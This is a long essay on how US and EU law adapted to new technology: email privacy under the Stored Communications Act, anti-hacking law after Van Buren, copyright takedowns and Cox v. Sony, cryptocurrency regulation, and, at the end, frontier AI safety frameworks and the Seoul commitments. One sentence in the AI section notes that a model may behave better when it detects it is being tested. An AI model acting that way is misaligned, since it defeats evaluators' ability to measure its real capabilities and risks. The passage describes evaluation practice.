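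In December 2010 a federal appeals court undid the 180-day rule in United States v. Warshak. The government suspected fraud at Steven Warshak's Ohio company, which sold Enzyte, a herbal pill advertised for "male enhancement". Using a subpoena and a court order, but no warrant, investigators got about 27,000 of Warshak's emails from his internet provider. The court ruled that this violated the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches. The judges compared an email provider to a post office, whose staff could open letters but have no right to hand them to the police. They held the Act unconstitutional so far as it let investigators read email without a warrant. But because the investigators had relied on the statute in good faith, the court allowed the evidence and upheld most of Warshak's convictions.

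The ruling bound courts in only four states, but Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and Facebook began to demand warrants from investigators nationwide. In 2013 the Justice Department told Congress that it saw no principled reason to treat email differently after 180 days. But the statute's text has not changed, and McCutcheon (2024) notes that it still lets the government obtain older messages with a subpoena. A small provider without a lawyer might comply with one. The Supreme Court has not ruled on email directly, but in 2018 it required a warrant for long-term phone location records, so it would probably agree with Warshak.

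Few people defend the 180-day rule, yet Congress has not repealed it. Bills to require a warrant for email of any age were already before both chambers in 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stored Communications Act*. The House passed one by 419 votes to none in 2016 and passed it again in 2017, but the Senate never did. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which investigates financial fraud but cannot obtain warrants, objected that it would lose access to evidence. Some senators wanted to add new powers for the FBI, and MIT Technology Review's *Why Congress Can't Seem to Fix This 30-Year-Old Law* predicted that the Trump administration would also favour such changes. The bill was probably also less urgent because the companies' practice already gave most users the protection it offered.

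Congress can amend this statute quickly when the police and the companies want the same thing. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that an American warrant issued under it could not reach emails Microsoft stored in Ireland. Investigators disliked the ruling, Microsoft wanted clear rules for data held abroad, and Congress changed the law less than two years later.

### An anti-hacking law for a world with few computers

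Congress also passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986. Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes a House report that described the Act's target as "the technologically sophisticated criminal who breaks into computerized data files". The Act made it a crime to use certain computers, mainly those of the government and banks, "without authorization" or in a way that "exceeds authorized access".

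The Act never defined authorisation, and it defined exceeding authorised access only as using permitted access to get information that the user "is not entitled so to obtain". Suppose a tax official may open any taxpayer's file for work and opens a neighbour's out of curiosity. On a broad reading, the official commits a federal crime because the permission covered only work. On a narrow reading, the official has broken an office rule but not this law, because the official had access to that file.

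This ambiguity mattered little while few people used computers at work. But in 1996 Congress extended the Act to any computer used in or affecting interstate commerce, which came to mean any machine with an internet connection. Congress had already let injured parties sue, and employers began to use the Act against staff who left for competitors. On the broad reading, an employee who broke company policy by checking football scores might be committing a crime.

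Courts disagreed for about twenty years. In 2010 an appeals court in Atlanta upheld the conviction of a Social Security employee who had looked up women he knew in the agency's database. In 2012 an appeals court in San Francisco ruled that employees of a recruitment firm had not broken the Act by taking confidential data from its system for a former colleague's rival business. Whether such conduct was a federal crime therefore depended on where it happened.

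The criminal penalties became a public controversy in January 2013, when the programmer Aaron Swartz killed himself while awaiting trial. He had downloaded millions of academic articles over the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's network, and several of the charges against him were under the Act. Members of Congress introduced a bill named after him to narrow the Act, but it never reached a vote.

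The Supreme Court settled much of the question in Van Buren v. United States (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police sergeant, had searched a licence-plate database for an acquaintance who offered him about $5,000 and was secretly working with the FBI. The justices threw out his conviction under the Act by six votes to three, holding that people exceed authorised access only when they enter files or databases that are off limits to them, whatever their motives. The majority said the government's reading would make criminals of millions of people, including those who break a website's terms by embellishing a dating profile. Justice Thomas argued in dissent that a valet who may park a car may not take it for a joyride, and objected that the majority was using modern habits to decide what Congress had meant in the 1980s.

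Dickinson, who opposes most technology-specific statutes, presents the Act as a cautionary example. His point about delay holds up, since the correction took thirty-five years. But the trouble came mostly from the growing number of people and machines that the word "authorization" applied to. The word is not a technical term and resembles permission in the old law of trespass, so a more general statute could have had the same problem.

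The Court left open whether only a technical barrier, such as a password, can put a file off limits, or whether a written policy can do so too. In 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge researchers who test computer security in good faith, but a later administration can withdraw that policy, and it does not stop companies from suing. The Supreme Court made the main fix to the law and prosecutors added to it, while Congress mostly made the law broader.

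### Notice and takedown

In the 1990s, internet companies feared that copyright owners would sue them over songs and pictures their customers posted, while the owners feared unlimited free copying. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 gave services that met certain conditions a "safe harbor" from liability for their users' infringement, and gave copyright owners a quick way to have material removed without going to court.

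For a website that hosts other people's uploads, the process works as follows:

1. The site names an agent to receive complaints and adopts a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers.
2. A copyright owner who finds an illegal copy sends the agent a notice that identifies the work and where the copy is. The notice must state a good-faith belief that the use is unlawful.
3. The site removes the copy "expeditiously" and tells the user who posted it.
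4. A user who thinks the removal was a mistake can send a counter-notice and agree to face a lawsuit in federal court.
5. The site passes this on to the copyright owner. Unless the owner sues, the site must put the material back after ten to fourteen working days.

In testimony to the House Judiciary Committee, Mohr called the last part a "put-back procedure". It partly addresses one of Judge Wilkinson's worries in the Zeran case, that people could silence lawful speech simply by complaining. The material still stays down for at least ten working days, and a user must risk a lawsuit to get it back.

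The Act does not require sites to look for infringement. In a suit by the media company Viacom against YouTube, an appeals court ruled in 2012 that a site must act when it knows about particular illegal copies, but not merely because it knows that many exist. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, explains that if general knowledge were enough, sites would have to search for infringement.

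### Digital locks and a review every three years

The same statute made it illegal to break the digital locks that control access to copyrighted works. Congress was thinking mainly of films and music, but software is copyrighted too. Manufacturers later put locked software into phones, cars, tractors and medical devices, so the law could stop a farmer from repairing a tractor.

The drafters had expected some problems of this kind. They wrote in permanent exceptions for purposes such as encryption research, and they let members of the public ask every three years for further exemptions from the ban on breaking locks. The Copyright Office collects evidence and advises the Librarian of Congress, who issues the exemptions. Each lapses after three years unless the Librarian renews it.

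In the tenth review, now under way, the U.S. Copyright Office received forty-three petitions to renew exemptions and intends to recommend renewing all but one of them (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). Opponents objected to the exemption for repairing medical devices, so its supporters must make their case again. The Office has grouped that request with the proposals for new exemptions and will accept comments on them from December 2026 to March 2027. The Office recommended only two exemptions in its first review, in 2000.

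The procedure has kept an ageing rule usable, but it has two weaknesses. The Librarian can exempt people who break a lock but not people who sell the tools to do it, so an exemption may be of little use to a farmer who can't write software. Exemptions also expire by default. In 2012 the Librarian declined to renew one that let people unlock new mobile phones to change carriers. More than 100,000 people signed a petition, and Congress restored the exemption in 2014, one of the few times it has intervened. By contrast, NIH's committee could make changes to the gene-splicing guidelines that stayed in force until somebody had a reason to alter them.

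The review also depends on whether the ban itself causes the difficulties that an exemption is meant to fix. In 2024 the Office rejected an exemption for research on the "trustworthiness" of AI systems, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). It concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mostly from AI companies' control over access to their own services, which an exemption would not change. In 2026 Shira Perlmutter, who heads the Office, told Congress it was time to consider making some exemptions permanent, including the one for farm machinery, according to ARL's *US Copyright Register Perlmutter Addresses Law and Policy Issues During Oversight Hearing* (2026).

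### Has the bargain held?

A column in Communications of the ACM, written in the late 2010s, described the Act's basic compromises as "surprisingly durable". Copyright owners had mostly held websites to the requirements of notice and takedown but had failed to make them do much more. The early lawsuits against file-sharing services had died down. The column gave part of the credit to courts, which had accepted many new uses of copyrighted material, and to streaming, which gave people an easy legal way to pay. This suggests that the Act lasted partly because the market reduced the pressure to change it.

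The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* (2020), the first full government study of the safe harbors, concluded that the balance Congress intended had been "tilted askew". Large services called the system a success, while copyright owners complained of "whack-a-mole", in which a file comes down and reappears elsewhere. The Office's project page, *Section 512 Study*, notes that users now upload hundreds of millions of items a day and that services receive over a million notices. A procedure that worked for single files on a few websites is poorly suited to that volume, although its steps still make sense. Some platforms have added automatic filters, such as YouTube's Content ID, but have offered them to only some copyright owners.

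The Office's finding depends heavily on the testimony of interested parties, because companies keep much of the data on takedowns private. Users complained instead that sites removed lawful material by mistake, as Authors Alliance's *US Copyright Office Issues Report on Section 512* (2020) points out. The Office proposed clarifications in twelve areas but no wholesale change. It later conceded, in a letter to two senators, that Congress probably could not deal with all twelve. An agency can alter the exemptions for digital locks by itself, but only Congress can rewrite notice and takedown, and it has not done so.

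### Cox v. Sony

The safe harbors give companies an incentive only if they could lose a lawsuit without that protection. The Supreme Court weakened that incentive in March 2026, in a case about the internet provider Cox Communications.

In 2013 and 2014, Sony and other record companies sent Cox more than 163,000 notices that its subscribers were sharing music illegally. Cox had a thirteen-step policy that began with warnings. Over those two years it cut off 32 subscribers for repeat infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox lost its safe harbor because it had not reasonably carried out a policy against repeat infringers. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion, nearly $100,000 for each of 10,017 works. An appeals court ordered a new trial on the amount but agreed that Cox was liable for contributing to the infringement.

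All nine justices ruled for Cox. Justice Thomas wrote for seven of them that a company is liable for its customers' infringement on this theory only if it encouraged them to infringe or offered a service tailored to infringement, and that knowing that they infringe is not enough. The record companies argued that the safe harbors would be pointless if providers had no duty to cut off repeat infringers. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains the Court's answer, which was that the safe harbors are a defence and create no liability.

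Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority's rule went much too far. She wrote that it "consigns the safe harbor provision to obsolescence", because internet providers no longer face any realistic risk if they ignore infringement. Ochoa adds that the majority relied on a 1984 case about video recorders without addressing an important difference. Sony had no further contact with buyers of its recorders, but an internet provider has a continuing relationship with subscribers and can learn which ones infringe.

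The effect on websites is less clear than on access providers like Cox. An access provider stores nothing for its users, so the takedown steps never applied to it. A website can take down a file after a notice, and if it doesn't, it could still face a separate claim that it profited directly from infringement it was able to stop. Cotropia and Gibson (2026), in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, warn that the majority opinion may create uncertainty across intellectual property law about liability for other people's infringement. One copyright lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Cox's Supreme Court Win Damaging—Not Fatal—to Copyright Owners* expects no material shift in online enforcement. Large platforms also have contracts with music and film companies that give them reason to keep removing copies.

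Perlmutter told a Senate subcommittee that the ruling had left a "hole in the law". She suggested that Congress might overturn it or let courts order providers to block certain websites. According to Holland & Knight (2026), such orders could be "no-fault" injunctions, which do not require a finding that the provider did anything wrong. In IPWatchdog's *The Register of Copyrights Is Wrong About Cox v. Sony* (2026), a supporter of the decision replies that cooperation between services and copyright owners remains intact. Ochoa doubts that Congress can write a bill acceptable to all the main interest groups. Congress does not appear to have passed one by early December, so nothing has yet replaced the incentive that the Court removed for access providers.

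## Cryptocurrency: a 1946 test, enforcement cases and purpose-written codes

Cryptocurrency had no statute of its own when it appeared in 2009. For most of the next sixteen years, American officials governed it mainly with older laws, often one lawsuit at a time. New York and the European Union wrote new codes for it, and in 2025 Congress passed a law covering part of the field.

A token is an entry in a blockchain, a digital ledger that many computers keep in sync so that people can transfer tokens without a bank. Bitcoin was the first. Anyone can create another, and a token may serve as money, a ticket to use some software, a stake in a business or a joke. A stablecoin is a token meant to hold a fixed price, usually one dollar. Most issuers promise to buy it back at that price and keep a reserve to do so.

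It was unclear which American agency was in charge of cryptocurrencies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices the sale of investments, so it covers tokens that are stakes in a business. The much smaller Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures, which are contracts on goods such as wheat. It can punish fraud in the goods themselves, but it does not license the markets where people buy them. Companies that move money for customers need licences from nearly every state. A stablecoin resembles a bank deposit, a money-market fund and a traveller's cheque, which are all regulated differently.

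### Orange groves and The DAO

The Securities Act of 1933 covers stocks, bonds and "investment contracts", a term it does not define. The U.S. Supreme Court defined it in *Securities & Exchange Commission v. W. J. Howey Co* (1946). The Howey company sold strips of a Florida citrus grove, many of them to guests at a hotel it ran. Most buyers also signed a contract under which a sister company grew, picked and sold the fruit and sent them the profits. The Court held that these buyers had bought an investment, regardless of the wording of the deeds to the land. State courts had been interpreting the same phrase in local investment laws for more than twenty years, so the Court's test was not wholly new.

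Lawyers usually divide the Howey test into four parts. The DAO, a fund that ran on the Ethereum blockchain and sold tokens to the public in 2016, shows how they apply.

| Part of the test | Howey's groves | The DAO's tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Investment of money | Buyers paid for strips of land | Buyers paid in Ether, Ethereum's own currency |
| Common enterprise | The company pooled the fruit | The fund pooled the Ether to pay for projects |
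| Expectation of profit | A share of the proceeds from the crop | A share of the projects' earnings, and a chance to resell the tokens |
| Efforts of others | The company's crews did the farming | The founders and the "curators" they picked screened the projects |

The last part was the hardest to apply because holders of DAO tokens could vote on projects. The SEC decided that the votes gave them little real control, because the curators chose which projects reached a vote and the token holders were scattered and mostly anonymous.

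The fund raised about $150 million, according to the National Law Review. In June 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in its code and moved about a third of the money, and most of Ethereum's users then agreed to rewrite the ledger to recover it. In July 2017 the SEC (2017) published a report on the case, warning token sellers that securities law could apply to them whatever technology they used, but it brought no charges. A law firm's note that month, JD Supra's *Blockchain and Digital Token Update*, welcomed the report but said it left important questions unanswered.

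### The coin offerings

The report came out during a boom in "initial coin offerings", in which start-ups sold new tokens to the public, often based on a short paper about software they had not yet written. These sales raised several billion dollars in 2017 alone. Many of the projects failed, and some were frauds from the start.

Jay Clayton, the SEC's chairman, told senators in February 2018 that every coin offering he had seen was a security. Four months later a senior SEC official said in a speech that sales of Ether were not securities transactions, because no single group ran the Ethereum network any more. Companies studied the speech as if it were law, although it was not legally binding. In April 2019 the SEC's staff published a framework to help companies apply the Howey test. Hester Peirce, a commissioner who thought the agency too strict, counted 38 considerations in it.

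Penalties varied widely. Block.one raised about $4 billion from its token sale and settled with the SEC in 2019 for $24 million, or 0.6 percent of the proceeds. The next year, the messaging company Telegram had to return more than $1.2 billion to investors and gave up its token.

### Ripple

The SEC sued Ripple, a San Francisco payments company, in December 2020, in the last days of Clayton's term. It accused Ripple of raising more than $1.3 billion by selling a token called XRP without registering the sales. In July 2023 Judge Analisa Torres reached a different answer for each kind of sale:

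- Ripple had sold about $729 million of XRP directly to institutions. These were securities sales, because the buyers knew that their money went to Ripple and expected it to raise the token's value.
- Ripple had sold about $757 million on public exchanges. These were not, because the buyers could not tell whether they were paying Ripple or some other owner.
- Ripple had also handed out about $609 million of XRP to employees and others as payment. Those people had invested no money.

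The ruling gave the protection of securities law to professional investors but not to members of the public who bought the same token on an exchange. Eighteen days later Judge Jed Rakoff, in the same courthouse, refused to follow it. His case concerned Terraform Labs, whose stablecoin and its sister token had collapsed in May 2022, wiping out about $40 billion.

In August 2024 Torres fined Ripple $125 million, after the SEC had asked for nearly $2 billion. Both sides appealed. In 2025 the SEC's new leaders agreed to accept $50 million, but Torres would not change her order, and both sides dropped their appeals that August. The case had lasted more than four and a half years, and no appeals court had decided whether Torres or Rakoff was right.

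### FTX

FTX, an exchange based in the Bahamas, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022 with about $8 billion of its customers' money missing. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had let his own trading firm use the money. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

Financial regulators already had rules to prevent this kind of theft. Stockbrokers must keep customers' assets separate from their own, and inspectors check that they do. But FTX's main exchange was offshore and officially closed to Americans, and its American arm relied mostly on state money-transfer licences designed for companies that wire money.

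Two parts of the group came under stricter rules. LedgerX, an American derivatives exchange that FTX had bought, held a CFTC licence and had to keep customers' funds separate, and those funds were intact. FTX's Japanese subsidiary also had to keep them separate, under rules that Japan had tightened after large thefts from two Tokyo exchanges. Its customers could withdraw their money again by February 2023. This is some evidence for borrowing established practice, but both businesses were small, and Bankman-Fried may have had less reason to raid them.

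The collapse also ended the chances of a bill Bankman-Fried had lobbied for, which would have given the CFTC more authority over crypto trading. Gary Gensler, the SEC's chairman since 2021, stepped up enforcement after the collapse. In June 2023 the agency sued Binance, the world's largest exchange, and a day later sued Coinbase, the largest in the United States.

### Could firms have known the rules?

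Gensler's defenders argued that the rules were already clear. Congress had deliberately defined securities broadly, and the Supreme Court had said the Howey test could adapt to the "countless and variable schemes" of people seeking other people's money. They argued that a detailed code would have shown promoters how to get around it, while lawsuits let the agency act at once against visible frauds, and each one left a reasoned decision for later judges. Not every defendant was surprised. Lawyers had warned Ripple in 2012 that there was some risk of XRP counting as an investment contract, and Torres rejected the company's claim that it had lacked fair notice about its sales to institutions.

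Critics called this approach "regulation by enforcement". Coinbase petitioned the SEC for tailored rules in July 2022. The agency refused in December 2023, and in January 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that the SEC had not adequately explained its refusal. The SEC had also allowed Coinbase to sell shares to the public in 2021, then sued it two years later for running the same business.

The Howey test settles whether securities law applies to a sale, but not what the seller must then do. Companies that wanted to comply faced a further difficulty because those requirements were written for ordinary companies. A share buyer needs to know about directors and profits, while a token buyer may care more about who can change the software. Paul Atkins, the SEC's current chairman, makes this point in *SEC Chair Atkins on Regulation Crypto Assets*, calling the old approach a "square peg in a round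 hole". Atkins used to advise the industry, but he is right that many of the rules date from the 1930s.

The complaint was weakest for coin offerings, where start-ups took the public's money and promised to build something valuable with it, much as Howey had done. It was strongest for trading on exchanges, where federal judges disagreed. Enforcement could have settled that question through appeals court rulings, but those take years, and the SEC changed its position before then.

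### The turn of 2025

Gensler left office on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to the presidency. The next day the SEC's acting chairman set up a Crypto Task Force to write clearer rules. By the end of May the agency had dropped its cases against Coinbase and Binance.

In March 2026 the SEC and CFTC jointly published *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets*. It sorts tokens into five groups, of which only "digital securities", such as ordinary shares recorded on a blockchain, are always securities. "Digital commodities", "digital collectibles" and "digital tools" are not securities, and whether a stablecoin is one depends on the details. Proskauer's *SEC releases Commission interpretation on application of securities laws to digital assets* notes that the examples of digital commodities include Bitcoin, Ether and XRP, the token that Ripple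 had spent years in court over.

The document also explains how securities law can start and stop applying to a token. If a start-up sells a token and promises to build a network for it, the sale is an investment contract even though the token is not a security. Once the start-up has kept its promises, people can trade the token freely. This fits Howey well enough, since an orange from the company's groves was never a security. It also partly answers the question that divided Torres and Rakoff.

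The agencies accept that the Howey test still binds them, and they replaced only the 2019 staff framework. Venable's *New Paradigm for Crypto Assets* (2026) warns companies that courts do not have to follow the replacement. A later commission could also withdraw it without first asking for public comment.

In August the SEC went further and proposed its own rules, called Regulation Crypto Assets. Under a "startup exemption" a company could raise up to $5 million over four years without registering the sale. Under a "fundraising exemption" it could raise up to $75 million a year if it disclosed more about its finances and, above certain amounts, had them audited. An issuer would leave the SEC's authority once it certified that it had finished the work it promised. Peirce first suggested a safe harbor of this kind in 2020. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes New "Regulation Crypto Assets"* calls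 the proposal the agency's first purpose-built regime for token sales, after nearly a decade of guidance and enforcement.

### New York's licence

New York started much earlier. Its Department of Financial Services opened an inquiry in August 2013, proposed a licence for virtual-currency businesses in July 2014 and issued the final rule in June 2015. The rule, known as the BitLicense, took eleven months from proposal to final version and less than two years from the start of the inquiry. During the inquiry, Mt. Gox, then the best-known Bitcoin exchange, lost hundreds of thousands of its customers' coins and went bankrupt.

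The department supervised banks and insurers, and its rule borrowed heavily from that work. Licensed firms had to hold capital, check customers' identities, keep their coins in full, appoint a compliance officer and admit examiners at least every two years. They also needed written approval for any materially new product. The rule exempted people who only wrote software, and shops that merely accepted Bitcoin. It did not settle which tokens were securities, a question a state could not decide for the SEC, and at first it made little allowance for small firms.

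About ten companies stopped serving New Yorkers when the rule took effect. The department issued its first licence, to the payments company Circle, that September. Three years after the rule came out, it had approved only about ten firms. In 2020, five years after the first applicants complained about cost and delay, it introduced a conditional licence that let a newcomer start business in partnership with an approved firm.

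Defenders of New York's licensing regime point out that FTX never had permission to operate there, but the regime did not keep every customer safe. Gemini, which held a New York trust charter, ran a programme that lent customers' coins to Genesis, whose lending arm had no BitLicense, although an affiliate did. Genesis froze withdrawals five days after FTX went bankrupt, and Gemini's customers waited until 2024 to get their coins back.

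The department has enforced the rule, at least against large firms. In January 2023, Coinbase agreed to pay a $50 million penalty for failings in its customer checks and to spend another $50 million fixing them. The BitLicense has lasted eleven years and produced a body of inspections and penalties, the sort of practice that the SEC's lawsuits produced more slowly. It is hard to measure how many companies stayed out of New York as a result.

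### The European code

The European Commission proposed its Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) in September 2020, the year after Facebook alarmed finance ministers with a plan for a global stablecoin. EU governments and the European Parliament reached a deal in June 2022 and adopted the text in the spring of 2023. The stablecoin rules applied from June 2024 and the rest from the end of that year. Member states could let existing firms carry on under national rules until 1 July 2026. The EU later phased in its AI Act in a similar way.

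MiCA took nearly six years from proposal to full effect, and much of its content came from older laws:

- A company that sells a token to the public must publish a "white paper" modelled on the prospectus for a share offering, but for most tokens no regulator has to approve it.
- Exchanges and other service providers need a licence, and one country's licence is valid across the EU, as it is for investment firms.
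- Only a bank or an electronic-money company may issue a stablecoin tied to a single currency. It must redeem the coin at face value and may not pay interest.
- Rules against insider dealing and manipulation follow those for stock markets.

The drafters left out services that run with no company in charge, most unique tokens such as digital art, and most crypto lending. They required the Commission to report on these gaps and on how the law was working, with a full review due by mid-2027 and proposed amendments if necessary. The law therefore provides for its own revision, although any amendment would still have to go through the whole legislative process.

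A long legislative process can leave a rule in place after events have exposed a weakness in it. MiCA requires stablecoin issuers to keep at least 30 percent of their reserves in bank deposits, and European regulators set the figure at 60 percent for the largest coins. On 10 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank failed while holding $3.3 billion of the reserve behind USDC, Circle's dollar stablecoin. USDC fell below 90 cents and recovered only after the American government guaranteed the bank's deposits. The European Parliament approved MiCA six weeks later with the deposit rule unchanged. Deposits let issuers pay people out quickly, and the law makes issuers spread them among banks, but lawmakers had just seen deposits become the weak point in USDC's reserve.

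Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin, cited the deposit rule among its reasons for not seeking a licence. By the spring of 2025 the main exchanges had stopped offering its coin to European customers, which is good evidence that the exchanges were complying. By July national regulators had licensed about forty service providers, a small fraction of the firms that had registered under earlier, lighter national rules.

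Because a licence from one EU country is valid in all of them, companies can look for a lenient regulator. In July 2025 the EU's securities authority found that Malta's regulator should have examined one application more thoroughly. France, Italy and Austria then called for central supervision of large firms, and in December 2025 the Commission proposed giving the job to the EU authority. Other European financial law has the same weakness, which the drafters copied along with the licensing system.

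### The GENIUS Act

Congress moved faster than Brussels, but on a much narrower subject. Senator Bill Hagerty introduced the GENIUS Act, a stablecoin bill, in February 2025, and Trump signed it on 18 July. Earlier drafts had circulated in the House since 2022, so those five months slightly understate how long the legislation took.

The Act treats a stablecoin issuer rather like a very narrow bank. Issuers must hold a dollar of safe assets, such as cash or Treasury bills of about three months, for every dollar of coins. They must publish the contents of the reserve every month and have an accounting firm examine the figures. If an issuer fails, coin holders are paid first. Much of this resembles guidance that New York's financial regulator gave the stablecoin issuers it supervised in 2022, so Congress had three years of one state's practice to draw on. Congress also kept a role for the states.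 A&O Shearman's *OCC issues proposed rules to implement the GENIUS Act* lists the permitted issuers as subsidiaries of insured banks, companies approved by a federal regulator and companies approved by a state regulator.

The Act bans stablecoin issuers from paying interest, because banks feared losing deposits. It does not clearly stop exchanges from rewarding customers for holding the same coins, and banks have been fighting to close that gap since. For stablecoins like Terraform's, which rely on a companion token instead of a reserve, the Act provides only for a government study. The Act also does not stop the president's family from profiting from its stablecoin business.

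Writing the detailed rules took longer than writing the law. Senator John Thune, the Republican leader, called the Act "a light-touch approach", according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). The main federal regulator is the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Its proposal to carry out the Act ran to 376 pages and set a minimum of $5 million in capital for new issuers, according to the Texas Bankers Association's *OCC issues proposed rule on stablecoin regulation* (2026). Congress had told regulators to finish by July 2026, but the OCC issued its final rule in October and left money laundering and sanctions to a separate rule with the Treasury, according to *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026). The rule and the Act both take effect on 18 January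 2027.

It is therefore too early to judge compliance. Companies seem to want the licences. In December 2025 the OCC gave conditional approval for national trust bank charters to five crypto firms, including Circle and Ripple, only four months after Ripple's lawsuit ended. The regulator is also enthusiastic about the industry. In its announcement of the final rule, reprinted in Traders Magazine's *US Office Of The Comptroller Of The Currency Finalizes Rule* (2026), it welcomes the Act for cementing the country's position as "the crypto capital of the world". The Atomic Energy Commission similarly combined promoting an industry with regulating it, and that arrangement ended badly.

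| | BitLicense | MiCA | GENIUS Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal to adoption | 11 months | 2 years 8 months | 5 months |
| Proposal to full effect | 11 months, then a queue for licences | 5 years 9 months | Nearly 2 years |
| Main source | Bank and money-transfer supervision | Prospectus, investment-firm and e-money law | Bank supervision, New York's stablecoin guidance |
| Main omission | Which tokens are securities | Services with no company in charge | Everything except stablecoins; rewards paid by exchanges |
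| Early evidence | About ten approvals in three years; large fines later | Exchanges dropped Tether; uneven national licensing | Charter applications; not yet in force |

### The CLARITY Act and the state of play

The larger American bill, the CLARITY Act, would have divided everything else between the two agencies. The House passed it in July 2025, and the Senate's version grew to more than 600 pages. On 15 September 2026 the bill needed 60 votes to move forward in the Senate and got 49, with 50 against. CBS News reports that four Republicans and all the Democrats who voted opposed it.

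NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) explains that the bill would have given most oversight to the CFTC. Critics suspected the industry of choosing the smaller, weaker regulator, which the industry denied. Davis-Diver (2026) points out in *The Big Crypto Whiff*, published in the left-leaning magazine The American Prospect, that the defeat came despite record spending by crypto companies on the midterm elections. If the Senate does not pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to start again in both chambers.

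The SEC's rules are still unfinished. Comments on Regulation Crypto Assets closed on 20 October (EconoTimes, *SEC Sets Oct. 20 Deadline for Comments on Crypto Offering Plan*, 2026), and the agency does not appear to have adopted it by early December. In late November the Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Chris Van Hollen asked the SEC to withdraw two crypto measures, saying they would open loopholes (Ishtiaque, *US Senators Warn SEC's Crypto Proposal Could Weaken Securities Laws and Oversight*, 2026). In September the agency granted an exemption for experiments with tokenized securities, which are shares and bonds recorded on a blockchain. In December Atkins said formal rules on them should follow in the coming months (CoinLab, *SEC's Atkins signals formal rules for tokenized securities*, 2026).

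The United States has a stablecoin law that takes effect in January, an interpretation that does not bind courts, and a proposed rule. More than nine years after the DAO report, the Howey test is still the only binding federal standard for whether an ordinary token is a security.

### Elections or evidence?

If the SEC was learning from its cases, its policy should have changed when the evidence did, and until 2025 it roughly did. The campaign against coin offerings and the Ripple lawsuit both began under Clayton, a Trump appointee. Gensler, a Democrat, continued the campaign and became stricter after the Terraform and FTX collapses, which were good reasons to be strict. In January 2024, he also allowed funds that hold Bitcoin to trade on stock exchanges, after a court had found the agency's refusal arbitrary.

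The change in 2025 followed the election much more closely. Trump had called Bitcoin a scam in 2021, but in July 2024 he promised a Bitcoin conference that he would fire Gensler, and the industry spent more than $100 million on that year's congressional races. The Coinbase case is the clearest evidence. A federal judge had ruled in March 2024 that most of it could go ahead, so the SEC was winning when it dropped the case eleven months later. The commission had no Democratic members left to dissent when it published its interpretation in March 2026.

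Politics only partly explains the new policy. The agency had lost in court on the Bitcoin funds and on Coinbase's petition, and Torres and Rakoff had shown that the Howey test gave no clear answer for trading on exchanges. An open-minded Democratic chairman might also have written something like the five categories, but it is hard to believe that such a chairman would have dropped every major case within months.

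Stablecoin policy changed less with elections. Eighteen Democratic senators voted for the GENIUS Act, and both parties could point to Terraform and the panic over USDC as reasons to require a safe reserve. The subject was narrow, the failures were recent and easy to understand, and bank supervisors already knew how to check a reserve. The question of which tokens are securities had none of these advantages, and the two agencies competing to answer it had different supporters in Congress.

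Written codes have been steadier than enforcement policy so far. MiCA survived the 2024 European elections, and the BitLicense has outlasted several heads of the department that wrote it. But neither has yet faced a government determined to undo it, and Democrats have run New York throughout, so their stability may be due as much to local politics as to the value of written rules. Atkins evidently thinks a statute is safer, since he told the SEC in August that only legislation could protect its new rules from "a future rogue regulator", meaning somebody like Gensler. The senators who asked him in November to withdraw those rules presumably worry more about the opposite kind of regulator.

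## Frontier AI: safety practice written by companies and evaluators

The companies that build frontier AI wrote the first detailed safety rules for it. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had followed by May 2024. These policies were voluntary, but California and the European Union have since required the largest developers to publish them. A few outside evaluators check some of the companies' work, usually by invitation.

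### How a frontier safety framework works

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy for handling models that may be dangerous. The company lists the capabilities it worries about, tests new models for them, and promises extra safeguards once a test shows that a model has one. Most frameworks cover cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Several also cover the automation of AI research, because models that improve their successors could advance faster than people can check them.

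For biological weapons, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. The company sets a threshold, such as a model that could substantially help a person with ordinary scientific training to make a known weapon.
2. Testers ask the model to plan laboratory work and fix experiments that have gone wrong. They may also compare beginners who use the model with beginners who have only the internet.
3. If the model reaches the threshold, the company adds filters that block dangerous answers. It also tightens security so that nobody can steal the model's weights, the numbers that make it work.
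4. If those safeguards are not ready, the company holds the model back.

Anthropic first applied its stricter safeguards in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. Its testers had not established that the model was over the threshold for those safeguards, but they could no longer rule it out. The first reactor committee put the burden of proof on designers in much the same way.

A capability test is a closer proxy for danger than training compute because it measures something the model can do. Its results can still be misleading, since testers may fail to bring out an ability that a determined criminal would find, and a model may behave better than usual if it detects that it is being tested.

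Anthropic modeled its rising AI safety levels on laboratory biosafety levels, which closely resemble the P1 to P4 scale in the 1976 gene-splicing guidelines. Biologists had learned what each level needed to contain from decades of laboratory infections, but Anthropic had no comparable experience to draw on.

### Sixteen signatures in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included the leading American developers, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, Mistral from France and Zhipu from China. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. If a company could not keep a risk below its thresholds, it promised not to develop or deploy the model.

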